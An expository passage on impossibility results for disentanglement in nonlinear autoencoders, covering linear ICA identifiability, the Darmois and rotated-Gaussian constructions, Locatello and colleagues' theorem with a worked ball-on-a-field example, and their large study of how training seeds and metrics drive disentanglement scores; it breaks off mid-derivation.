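# Disentanglement impossibility results for nonlinear autoencoders, and what they imply for recovering latent factors

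## What does it mean to recover the factors behind data?

Disentanglement is the task of recovering, from data alone, the separate hidden variables that produced the data. A photograph of a room depends on where the lamp stands, how bright it is and where the camera points, but the photograph is only a grid of pixel values. Researchers have trained autoencoders, a type of neural network, on such images, hoping that each number in the network's internal code would track one hidden variable. Impossibility results are theorems about when this hope has no basis. Many different sets of hidden variables can explain the same data equally well, and the data alone then can't be used to tell which set produced them. The problem also matters to researchers who train autoencoders on another network's internal activations and treat the resulting codes as a list of what that network represents.

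### Factors, latents and the autoencoder

In the usual set-up, a few hidden variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), called the factors, follow some probability distribution. An unknown function f, called the generating function or mixing function, turns them into an observation x = f(z). For an image, x may have many thousands of coordinates, far more than d. Theorists normally assume that f is smooth and invertible, so that every possible image corresponds to exactly one setting of the factors. The analyst sees many samples of x but never z or f.

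An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps x to a code of a few numbers called latents, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an approximation of x. Training adjusts both until the reconstruction error is small. If reconstruction is perfect, the latents describe the data completely, as the factors do. The two descriptions may still differ, so it helps to reserve "factor" for what generated the data and "latent" for what the encoder computes.

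A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution. For each x the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z | x). Training draws a random code z from this distribution and passes it to the decoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, write the loss as a sum of two terms:

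loss = −log p(x | z) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction term, −log p(x | z), is large when the decoder assigns a low probability to the observation given the sampled code. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a fixed prior p(z), usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every x, but then the code carries no information about x and reconstruction is worse, so training balances the two terms. Neither term includes the true factors, because nobody has observed them.

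In a disentangled code, changing one factor changes only one latent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls the term "disentanglement" vague, and researchers measure several properties under that name. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses metrics that separate modularity, the degree to which each latent encodes only one factor, from compactness, the degree to which each factor is encoded in only one latent. A code that stores an object's angle as a sine in one latent and a cosine in another is modular but not compact. When there are as many latents as factors, the ideal is a one-to-one match between them.

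### A ball on a field

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a ball on a field. Suppose that a camera looks straight down and nothing varies except the ball's position. Two factors are enough to describe every picture. One choice is the Cartesian pair (h, v), the ball's horizontal and vertical distance from the centre spot. Another is the polar pair (r, φ), its straight-line distance from the centre and its direction. Converting between them is school trigonometry:

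h = r cos φ and v = r sin φ

If f generates the picture from h and v, then g(r, φ) = f(r cos φ, r sin φ) generates the same picture from r and φ. An autoencoder with polar latents can therefore reconstruct the pictures as well as one with Cartesian latents.

If the ball rolls due east from a spot north-east of the centre, only h changes in the Cartesian description, but both r and φ change in the polar one. If it rolls directly away from the centre, only r changes in the polar description, but both h and v change in the Cartesian one. Each code looks entangled when scored against the other, so which one a researcher reports as a failure depends on which coordinates they take as the true factors.

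Statistical independence can sometimes decide between the two pairs of coordinates. Two variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, h and v are independent, but r and φ are not, because the largest distances are possible only towards the corners. Requiring independence therefore favours the Cartesian pair, as Simon and colleagues point out. On a circular field it favours the polar pair, because distance and direction are independent but h and v are not, since a ball at the far eastern edge must have v close to zero. The code that independence selects thus depends on where the ball tends to be, and it need not be the one that a person finds natural.

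Researchers disagree about whether the definition of disentanglement should include independence. Nelson and colleagues treat disentanglement as the case in which the true factors are independent. Simon and colleagues object that hair length and gender are clearly distinct factors of a portrait, yet they are correlated. Most of the theory still relies on the independence assumption, which works very well in the linear case.

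### When do the data determine the answer?

Formally, whether the factors can be recovered is a question of identifiability. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of some parameter. Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable if any two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal. Identifiability is a property of the model regardless of the fitting method, and a larger sample can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

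Their example is a coin whose parameter is the probability of heads, which enough tosses reveal. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Both μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 5, σ = 5 give heads about 84% of the time, so no sequence of tosses can distinguish them.

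The tosses still reveal the ratio of μ to σ. All pairs (μ, σ) with the same ratio form an equivalence class, and the data determine the class but not which pair in it is the true one. The parameters are then said to be identifiable "up to" a common rescaling. Most claims about recovering factors have this form, and how useful they are depends on what follows "up to".

Some ambiguities are harmless. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and so are their units and signs, since a position can be measured in metres or centimetres, and from left to right or right to left. If f is nonlinear, the units may even stretch unevenly, as when one records the logarithm of a brightness instead of the brightness itself. Simon and colleagues allow for these changes by defining the generating process as identifiable if any two models with the same data distribution differ only by a reordering of the factors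 and a separate re-expression of each one. Each latent then still corresponds to one factor. The definition does not allow a change from Cartesian to polar coordinates, because that mixes the two coordinates.

Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. The properties differ in what the latents should agree with. Both are defined using the set of all encoders that reach the lowest possible expected loss on the data distribution, and a fixed set H of simple transformations, such as rotations or reorderings.

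- Statistical identifiability up to H means that for any two of these encoders, e₁ and e₂, some transformation h in H gives e₁(x) = h(e₂(x)), so independent training runs yield the same representation apart from h.
- Structural identifiability up to H means that for each of these encoders e, some h in H turns e(x) into the true factors z.

Both definitions also have an approximate version, with equality up to an error ε. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because runs that all match the truth also match one another. (The approximate version of this implication requires a mild bound on H.) The converse is false. If a hundred training runs on the ball pictures all return r and φ, the result is reproducible but wrong for anyone who wanted h and v. Nelson and colleagues give a more familiar example, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Under the usual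 conditions for regression, the best line is unique, so every analyst with enough data finds the same slope, even though the true relationship has no single slope.

Agreement between runs is thus evidence only of statistical identifiability. The size of H also matters, because a representation that is identifiable up to rotation may still have every factor mixed into every latent.

### The linear case

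Psychologists encountered the rotation problem in factor analysis long before autoencoders, when they tried to explain many correlated test scores by a few underlying abilities. In the simplest case, the generating function is linear, x = Az, where the invertible matrix A mixes the factors.

Let there be two factors, independent and each standard Gaussian. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp( −(z₁² + z₂²)/2 )

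The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so its contours are circles. Rotate the factors by any angle α:

y₁ = z₁ cos α − z₂ sin α and y₂ = z₁ sin α + z₂ cos α

Suppose the data are x = Az, where the factors z are independent standard Gaussians. Applying a rotation R gives new factors Rz, which are also independent standard Gaussians. Replacing A with AR⁻¹ then leaves the data unchanged, because x = Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz). With two factors and a 45-degree rotation, each new factor is an equal blend of the two old ones, yet no test on x can show that the blends are wrong.

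We can also see this by counting. The covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For d factors, they provide d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers, but A has d² entries. With ten factors, that is 55 numbers for 100 unknowns, and the missing 45 are the angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions. Forré (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the Gaussian exception is not an artefact of the proofs. It also matters for autoencoders, because the standard prior of a VAE has the same rotational symmetry.

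Other distributions lack that symmetry. If two independent factors are uniform between −1 and 1, the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, so an extreme value of one new coordinate forces the other to be near zero. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. Because of this, independent component analysis (ICA) can separate recorded mixtures of signals into the original sources by searching for linear combinations of the observed variables that are independent.

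Pierre Comon's 1994 paper on ICA contains the standard uniqueness theorem, which Nelson and colleagues restate. Suppose the data are a noiseless linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. Then any other way of writing the data as a linear mixture of independent variables uses the same mixing matrix, apart from the order and scale of its columns. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the underlying mathematics to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

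For two factors with smooth densities p₁ and p₂, their proof shrinks to a few lines. One first rescales and decorrelates the data, after which only a rotation (perhaps with a reflection) remains unknown. Suppose that the rotated variables y₁ and y₂ defined above are also independent. Their joint log-density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative, once by y₁ and once by y₂, must be zero everywhere. But the same log-density also equals log p₁(z₁) + log p₂(z₂), with z₁ = y₁ cos α + y₂ sin α and z₂ = −y₁ sin α + y₂ cos α. Taking the mixed derivative of this expression gives

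cos α · sin α · [ (log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂) ] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂

The equation holds only if α is a multiple of 90 degrees or the bracket is zero for every combination of z₁ and z₂. In the first case, the rotation only swaps the factors or flips their signs. In the second, the second derivatives of both log-densities must equal the same constant, so both log-densities are quadratic and both factors are Gaussian. A single non-Gaussian factor therefore rules out every rotation that mixes the two.

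The central limit theorem gives the usual intuition for how ICA finds the factors. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can find the factors by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the claim about sums is strictly true only for variables with the same distribution.

The theorem assumes that the data arose from a linear mixture of independent factors. Nelson and colleagues warn that otherwise a linear decomposition into independent components may not exist. Forré proves that the factors remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise if the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent and no factor can be split into a Gaussian part and an independent remainder. The second condition is stronger than requiring each factor to be non-Gaussian.

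*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) shows that the factor values behind an individual observation stay uncertain when only a few variables are measured, even if every parameter of the linear factor model is known. This is because each measured variable adds its own unknown noise term. If the best estimate of a factor has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the factor, two versions of the factor that both satisfy the model can be uncorrelated with each other. This uncertainty disappears only as the number of measured variables grows without limit.

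For noise-free linear mixtures, independence is enough to recover the factors up to order and scale, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian. But images of a ball are not linear in its position, and the change from Cartesian to polar coordinates isn't linear either, so Comon's theorem does not apply here. Suppose that h and v are independent standard Gaussians. Then r and φ are also independent, since every direction is equally likely at every distance, and independence doesn't distinguish between the two codes. In the linear problem, allowing at most one Gaussian factor removes this kind of ambiguity. Is independence, with the same restriction, also enough when f may be any smooth invertible function?

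## Why do nonlinear models admit infinitely many latent solutions?

Independence is not enough to identify the factors when f may be any smooth invertible function, and excluding Gaussian factors doesn't help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one limits the space of mixing functions. These solutions differ by more than the order and scale of the factors. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits their paper with two general ways of constructing wrong solutions. The first builds independent latents directly from the data, using a method Darmois published in 1952. The second starts from any solution, including the true one, and transforms its latents without changing their distribution.

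### The Darmois construction

The construction relies on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that a variable is at or below a given value. If we put a continuous variable through its own CDF, the result is always uniform between 0 and 1. For example, if we replace each adult's height with its percentile in the population, written as a fraction, a tenth of adults fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, whatever the distribution of heights.

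Now take two correlated variables, height x₁ and weight x₂. The construction has one step for each:

1. Compute y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the person's height percentile.
2. Compute y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height.

y₂ is a percentile within each height group, so it has the same uniform distribution at every height. This makes it independent of height, and therefore of y₁. The pair (y₁, y₂) is uniform on the unit square even though height and weight are correlated.

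Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, give the general rule for n observed variables:

yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | X₁ = x₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁ = xᵢ₋₁)

Each new latent is uniform whatever values the earlier ones take, so all n are independent. The steps are also reversible, since we can recover the height from its percentile, and then the weight from the height and y₂. The construction therefore provides an encoder with independent latents and a decoder with perfect reconstruction, which are the only requirements of nonlinear ICA.

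Nothing in these steps refers to the true factors, and the latents can be far from them. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the data are their sum and difference, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. Given the sum, and as long as it is at most 1, z₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and that sum. The construction then yields

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂)

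One latent encodes the sum of the two factors and the other encodes the first factor's share of that sum. (The formulas differ slightly when the sum exceeds 1.) At z = (0.2, 0.4) the latents are about (0.18, 0.33). Raising z₁ alone to 0.4 changes them to (0.32, 0.50), so changing one factor changes both latents. Linear ICA would recover z₁ and z₂ from the same data, because the data are a linear mixture of non-Gaussian factors. This nonlinear alternative doesn't contradict Comon's theorem, which compares only linear decompositions.

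The order of the observed variables is arbitrary, and Gresele and colleagues note that a different order gives a different solution. For example, one could start with the weight percentile and then take the height percentile among people of the same weight. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can also apply any transformation to the data before starting. Almost any smooth function of the data can therefore be the first latent, and the construction can always produce the remaining latents. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion.

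Knowing more about the factors' distributions does not help here, although non-Gaussianity helped in the linear case. Once the latents are uniform, an inverse CDF can turn each one separately into a variable with any distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that one can reproduce the distributions of the original factors exactly without recovering the factors. Gresele and colleagues observe that the construction also works on mixtures of dependent factors, so finding independent latents does not show that the true factors were independent.

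One limitation of the construction is that it produces as many latents as observed variables, while an image has thousands of pixels and perhaps a handful of factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) notes that in such cases the construction does not directly yield a wrong solution. Rearranging the latents of an existing solution still yields a wrong one.

### Maps that preserve the distribution

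A map a from the space of factors to itself is measure-preserving if a(z) has the same distribution as z. Given such a map, define new factors ẑ = a(z) and a new generating function f̂ that first undoes a and then applies f. For every setting of the factors,

f̂(ẑ) = f(a⁻¹(a(z))) = f(z) = x

The new model produces the same images with the same probabilities, and its factors have the same distribution as the old model's. The argument does not depend on the number of pixels.

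Some measure-preserving maps are harmless, such as a swap of two factors with the same distribution, but the rotations of Gaussian factors in the linear case mix the factors. Nonlinear models allow many more maps that do this. For example, with two independent standard Gaussian factors, one can rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, say 10 degrees at distance 1 and 20 degrees at distance 2. Each circle around the origin maps onto itself, and all directions on it are equally likely, so the distribution does not change. The angle can be any smooth function of the distance, so this construction alone gives infinitely many solutions.

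Gresele and colleagues describe a "rotated-Gaussian" map for factors that are not Gaussian. It converts each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotates these variables together and converts them back. Each rotation angle gives a different map, so one solution yields infinitely many others. This map is also central to the best-known impossibility theorem for disentanglement.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

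Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, state the result as their Theorem 1. Let there be d > 1 factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d), and call the set of values that z can take its support. Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions a from the support to itself with two properties:

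- For all i and j, ∂aᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 at almost every point u.
- For all u in the support, P(a(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u).

The first property means that a small change in any one factor changes every new coordinate. Locatello and colleagues call z and a(z) "completely entangled" in that case. The second property means that a is measure-preserving. "Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of points with zero volume.

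Their proof constructs the functions explicitly. Write Fᵢ for the CDF of factor i and Φ for the CDF of a standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each factor zᵢ by Fᵢ(zᵢ). This gives d independent uniform variables.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each of them, which turns them into d independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Apply Φ to each coordinate, which makes it uniform again, and then Fᵢ⁻¹, which restores the original distribution of factor i.

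The first two steps transform each factor separately, so they don't mix the factors. Multiplying by the orthogonal matrix A rotates the Gaussians, possibly with a reflection, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as in the linear case. But because A has no zero entries, each new Gaussian is a linear combination of all the old ones. The last step again transforms each coordinate separately. Every step is invertible, so the whole map is a bijection, and its output has the same distribution as its input.

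It remains to check the derivatives. Let sᵢ(zᵢ) = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(zᵢ)) stand for the first two steps together. The new coordinates then satisfy

sᵢ(aᵢ(z)) = Aᵢ₁ s₁(z₁) + … + Aᵢd s_d(z_d)

Differentiating both sides with respect to zⱼ gives

∂aᵢ/∂zⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ′(zⱼ) / sᵢ′(aᵢ(z))

Each sᵢ is increasing, so both derivatives on the right are positive at almost every point. Since Aᵢⱼ is nonzero by choice, the left-hand side is also nonzero at those points.

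The proof must also show that infinitely many suitable matrices exist. For any α between 0 and 0.5, let v be the vector with first entry √α and all other entries √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, is orthogonal. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and its off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, and none of these is zero. (The published proof omits the factor 2 in the off-diagonal entries, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Each α gives a different matrix and hence a different map.

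Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that infinitely many solutions exist. Locatello and colleagues consider the main novelty of their theorem to be the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. They add that the result is intuitive for Gaussians but also holds for distributions without rotational symmetry, such as a uniform distribution on a square.

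### A worked example

In the earlier example, the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, so its horizontal and vertical positions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are independent uniform factors. Suppose the ball is at (0.9, 0.5), near the right edge and halfway up, and let A be a rotation by 45 degrees.

The factors are already uniform, so the first step changes nothing. A standard Gaussian variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9 and below 0 with probability 0.5, so the second step maps (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0). The rotation multiplies 1.28 by cos 45° for one coordinate and by sin 45° for the other, both about 0.71, which gives (0.91, 0.91). A standard Gaussian variable is below 0.91 with probability about 0.82, so the new coordinates are (0.82, 0.82).

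Lowering the first factor alone to 0.5 moves the ball to the centre of the field. The Gaussian values become (0, 0), the rotation leaves them unchanged, and the new coordinates are (0.5, 0.5). Both new coordinates fell by 0.32, although only one factor changed. The table adds two more positions.

| Factors | Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
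| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |

Each set of coordinates is entangled relative to the other. Between the first and last rows, both original factors change, but only the first new coordinate does. Anyone who took the new coordinates as the true factors would therefore say that horizontal and vertical position were entangled.

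Requiring independence rules out polar coordinates on this field but not the new coordinates, which have the same independent, uniform distributions as the Cartesian pair. An autoencoder that used the new coordinates as latents could also reconstruct every picture, because its decoder could first convert them back into positions.

### Why more data cannot help

Locatello and colleagues apply the theorem to any unsupervised method, which receives observations x but no information about the factors. Suppose the method returns a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors z. Another model, with factors a(z), produces the same distribution of observations, and the code is entangled with respect to those factors. The observations can't be used to tell which model produced them, so the method's code must be entangled with respect to the factors of at least one model.

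A larger sample doesn't help distinguish the two models, because they assign exactly the same probability to any set of images. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so an analyst who considered one model twice as plausible before seeing the data should still consider it twice as plausible afterwards. An infinite unlabelled sample would reveal the distribution of x exactly, but both models have that distribution, so the sample still wouldn't show which model's factors are the true ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example according to the most similar labelled ones, can become as accurate as the problem allows when the number of examples grows without limit.

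A better optimiser doesn't help either, because both models can fit the data perfectly. The usual Gaussian prior of a VAE also doesn't help, and Hyvärinen and colleagues think it makes matters worse, because a rotation alone can then mix the factors, without the conversion steps in the proof.

### Why the causal model stays undetermined

Two models can match on every observation and still predict different effects of an intervention. Suppose the ball is at (0.9, 0.5) and we set the first causal factor to 0.5 while holding the second fixed. If the causal factors are horizontal and vertical position, the ball moves to the centre. If they are the new coordinates from the worked example, the first falls from 0.82 to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.82, which moves the ball to a position of about (0.74, 0.74).

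Locatello and colleagues relate their theorem to a familiar argument from causality research that any given distribution of x can come from infinitely many generative models, any one of which could be the true causal model. For example, no number of pictures of balls at rest would show which model's predictions are right. Even if an autoencoder's latents are independent and reconstruct every image perfectly, they may therefore be the variables of a wrong causal model.

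The same difficulty arises when the variables of interest are observed and only the direction of causation is in question. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent disturbance. If x₁ causes x₂, Hyvärinen and colleagues write this as

x₁ = f₁(e₁) and x₂ = f₂(x₁, e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the disturbances. The Darmois construction, run backwards, has exactly this form, with the percentiles y₁ and y₂ as the disturbances. Starting with height gives a model in which height causes weight. Starting with weight gives one in which weight causes height, and both reproduce the joint distribution perfectly. In the linear case, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the causal structure is identifiable if the disturbances are independent and non-Gaussian and no variable causes itself through a loop. For nonlinear models, researchers have to restrict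 the functions or make further statistical assumptions about the disturbances.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The theorem assumes independent factors, but many real factors are correlated. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, keep this assumption but expect a similar result without it. Gresele and colleagues go further and state that, when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, no fixed prior over the factors is enough for identifiability. The Darmois construction shows why. It can turn dependent factors into independent uniform variables, which one can convert to Gaussians and rotate before undoing both conversions. The resulting variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but in general each one mixes several of those factors. Knowing how hair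 length and gender correlate in a set of portraits would therefore not be enough to recover those factors.

A density also requires factors that vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't cover a factor such as shape when it has only three possible values. Discrete factors can be ambiguous too. For example, the results of two fair coin flips are independent. The result of the first flip and whether the two flips match are also independent, and each pair can be worked out from the other.

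The assumption about generating functions matters more. The alternative function f̂ is smooth and invertible whenever f and a are, but it may be far more contorted than f, and further restrictions on the generating function can exclude it. Linear ICA avoids the problem this way. If the factors are uniform and f is linear, a rotated-Gaussian map that mixes them makes f̂ nonlinear, so the restriction to linear functions rules it out. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also proved that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if f preserves angles and some other conditions hold. Gresele and colleagues regard the standard counterexamples as untypical of real processes. In the Darmois solution, the first observed variable depends on only one latent, and the rotated-Gaussian solution has a generating function tailored to the distribution of the factors. That is a reason to look for further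 assumptions that exclude these solutions, since independence alone does not.

The constructions also treat observations as independent draws, with no information in their order. Hyvärinen's *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, limits the 1999 result to data without temporal structure. In a time series, each factor should be independent of the other factors' past values as well as their present ones, and a wrong solution may fail these additional conditions.

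The theorem requires only that the derivatives be nonzero, so it doesn't show how large the entanglement is. A rotation by a hundredth of a degree meets that condition without doing noticeable harm. But the same argument works for a rotation by 45 degrees, where each new Gaussian value gives the two old ones equal weight, so even approximate disentanglement isn't guaranteed.

The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. Every unsupervised method fails on some data-generating processes, but the theorem does not imply that it fails on all of them, or on any particular dataset. In the example of the computer-simulated coin, a program that always assumes σ = 1 will estimate μ correctly whenever σ is 1, even though the tosses provide no evidence for that assumption. Similarly, an autoencoder that tends to learn horizontal and vertical position will succeed if those are the factors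 behind the pictures.

Locatello and colleagues argue that recovering the true factors requires inductive biases in both the method and the data: the method must favor some solutions over others, and the data must come from a process for which the favored solutions are the true ones. A network may happen to converge to z instead of a(z), and they trained more than 12,000 models partly to find out how reliably existing methods do so. Good benchmark results are compatible with the theorem because the benchmark's factors may match the method's bias. Researchers can confirm that match because they already know the factors. On a new dataset with unknown factors, the reasons to trust the latents are only as strong as the reasons to believe that the method's bias suits the data.

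## How much do the recovered factors depend on the training run?

The impossibility theorem doesn't show which of the many equally good codes an autoencoder will return in practice. Locatello and colleagues investigated this in 2019 by training six variants of the VAE on seven image datasets, with six settings of each variant's main hyperparameter and 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random numbers that training uses, such as the network's initial weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed share the architecture, the loss and the data.

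### The 2019 experiment

All six variants change the VAE loss in a way that should favour independent latents.

- β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a constant β. With β = 1 it is the ordinary VAE, and larger values push the codes harder towards the prior.
- AnnealedVAE keeps the KL term close to a target that rises during training, so that the code can carry more information as training goes on.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on the total correlation of the latents, which they estimate in different ways.
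- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise covariances between latents, the first for the encoder's means and the second for the sampled codes.

The total correlation is

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · … · q(z_d) )

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. It is zero exactly when the latents are independent. The hyperparameter that Locatello and colleagues varied is the regularisation strength, which is the weight of the penalty or, for AnnealedVAE, the final target.

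The experiments required datasets with known factors. In dSprites, a white shape varies in form, size, orientation and position. Three harder versions add random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB contain images of three-dimensional objects. All models had the same convolutional architecture, ten latents and 300,000 training steps. The factors were independent and uniformly distributed, which should suit methods that look for independent latents.

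### Scoring a code against known factors

Locatello and colleagues scored every model on six metrics, all of which require the true factors. One is the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(v; z) between a latent v and a factor z is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each of the K factors, one finds the two latents with the highest mutual information, takes the difference, and divides it by the factor's entropy H, which is the total uncertainty about it:

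MIG = (1/K) · Σₖ [ I(v_first; zₖ) − I(v_second; zₖ) ] / H(zₖ)

Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If one latent reveals the value and the others carry no information about it, the factor contributes (2 − 0)/2 = 1. If two latents each reveal the value, the factor contributes (2 − 2)/2 = 0.

The FactorVAE score, which comes from the same work as the FactorVAE method, works differently:

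1. Pick one factor, fix it at a random value, and generate 64 images in which all the other factors vary.
2. Encode the images and compute the variance of each latent, divided by its variance over the whole dataset.
3. Record the latent with the smallest ratio, since a latent that encodes the fixed factor should barely move.

After 10,000 rounds, a simple classifier assigns each latent to the factor that was most often paired with it. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new rounds.

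The FactorVAE score and the MIG can disagree completely. If a code stores an object's angle as a sine in one latent and a cosine in another, both latents stay constant when the angle is fixed, so the FactorVAE score can be perfect. The MIG for the angle is zero, because the two latents are equally informative about it. Both metrics also depend on which factors count as the true ones. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of colour, which can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learns one description scores lower if the benchmark uses the other.

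In the 2019 experiment, all six metrics except modularity ranked the models in broadly similar ways. Agreement was strong on dSprites and on its coloured and *Scream* versions, but mild on the other four datasets. Locatello and colleagues extended the study in 2020 to more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven metrics. They found systematic differences between metrics, both because the metrics define disentanglement differently and because they use different methods to estimate how latents relate to factors.

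Newer results show the same problem. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares seven earlier methods on Cars3D. Six of them average between 0.85 and 0.98 on the FactorVAE score, but only between 0.14 and 0.27 on DCI disentanglement, a metric based on how much each latent helps to predict each factor. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the order of the methods changes too. FactorVAE scores higher than DisCo on the first metric (0.906 to 0.855) and lower on the second (0.161 to 0.271). *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), which tests the metrics themselves, reports that DCI and MIG need about 500 samples or more to be trustworthy. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000, so sample size is probably not the main problem in their study. A more basic flaw is that when factors depend on each other, metrics can fail to distinguish disentanglement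 from how well one factor predicts another.

### How much of the score comes from the seed?

Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's score from its training settings, to separate the influence of the method, the regularisation strength and the seed. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over all metrics and datasets. Adding the regularisation strength raised this to 59%. The other 41% is variation between runs with identical settings, which they attribute to the seed. Some of it may be noise in the metrics, since each score depends on a random sample of images.

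The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The table gives the shares for MIG, except in the last column, which gives the unexplained share for the FactorVAE score.

| Dataset | MIG: method alone | MIG: method and strength | MIG: unexplained | FactorVAE score: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 11% | 29% | 71% | 75% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% | 58% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
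| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% | 17% |
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% | 46% |
| Color-dSprites | 26% | 76% | 24% | 39% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% | 19% |

No method was consistently better than the others. On Cars3D, a run with a lucky seed and a poor regularisation strength often beat a run with an unlucky seed and a good regularisation strength. A researcher who trained each method once could easily have credited a new loss function with an improvement that was due to the seed.

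The percentages apply only to this set of models. Locatello and colleagues chose the regularisation strengths in advance and didn't vary the architecture, the optimiser or the number of latents. A wider range of strengths would probably have explained more of the variation in scores. The scores may also understate how much runs differ, because two models with the same score can have different latents.

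Later work supports the finding that seeds matter, but the size of the effect differs by method. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the DCI score of β-VAE on dSprites ranges from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, and that of DIP-VAE-II from 0.096 to 0.314. The ordinary VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE vary little. The standard deviation for FactorVAE on Shapes3D is 0.031. But *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports a spread of 0.082 for the same method, dataset and metric, so a method's stability also seems to depend on its implementation.

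### Independent samples, correlated codes

Locatello and colleagues also checked whether the six methods produce independent latents, as intended. Training uses sampled codes, but researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation. For each model, the study fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 sampled codes and another to 10,000 means, then computed the total correlation of each. Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised the total correlation of the means, except with DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means.

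Some algebra shows how both can happen. A sampled latent is its mean plus noise, and the noise in one latent is independent of the noise in the others. The covariance matrices over the dataset therefore satisfy

Σ_sampled = Σ_mean + N

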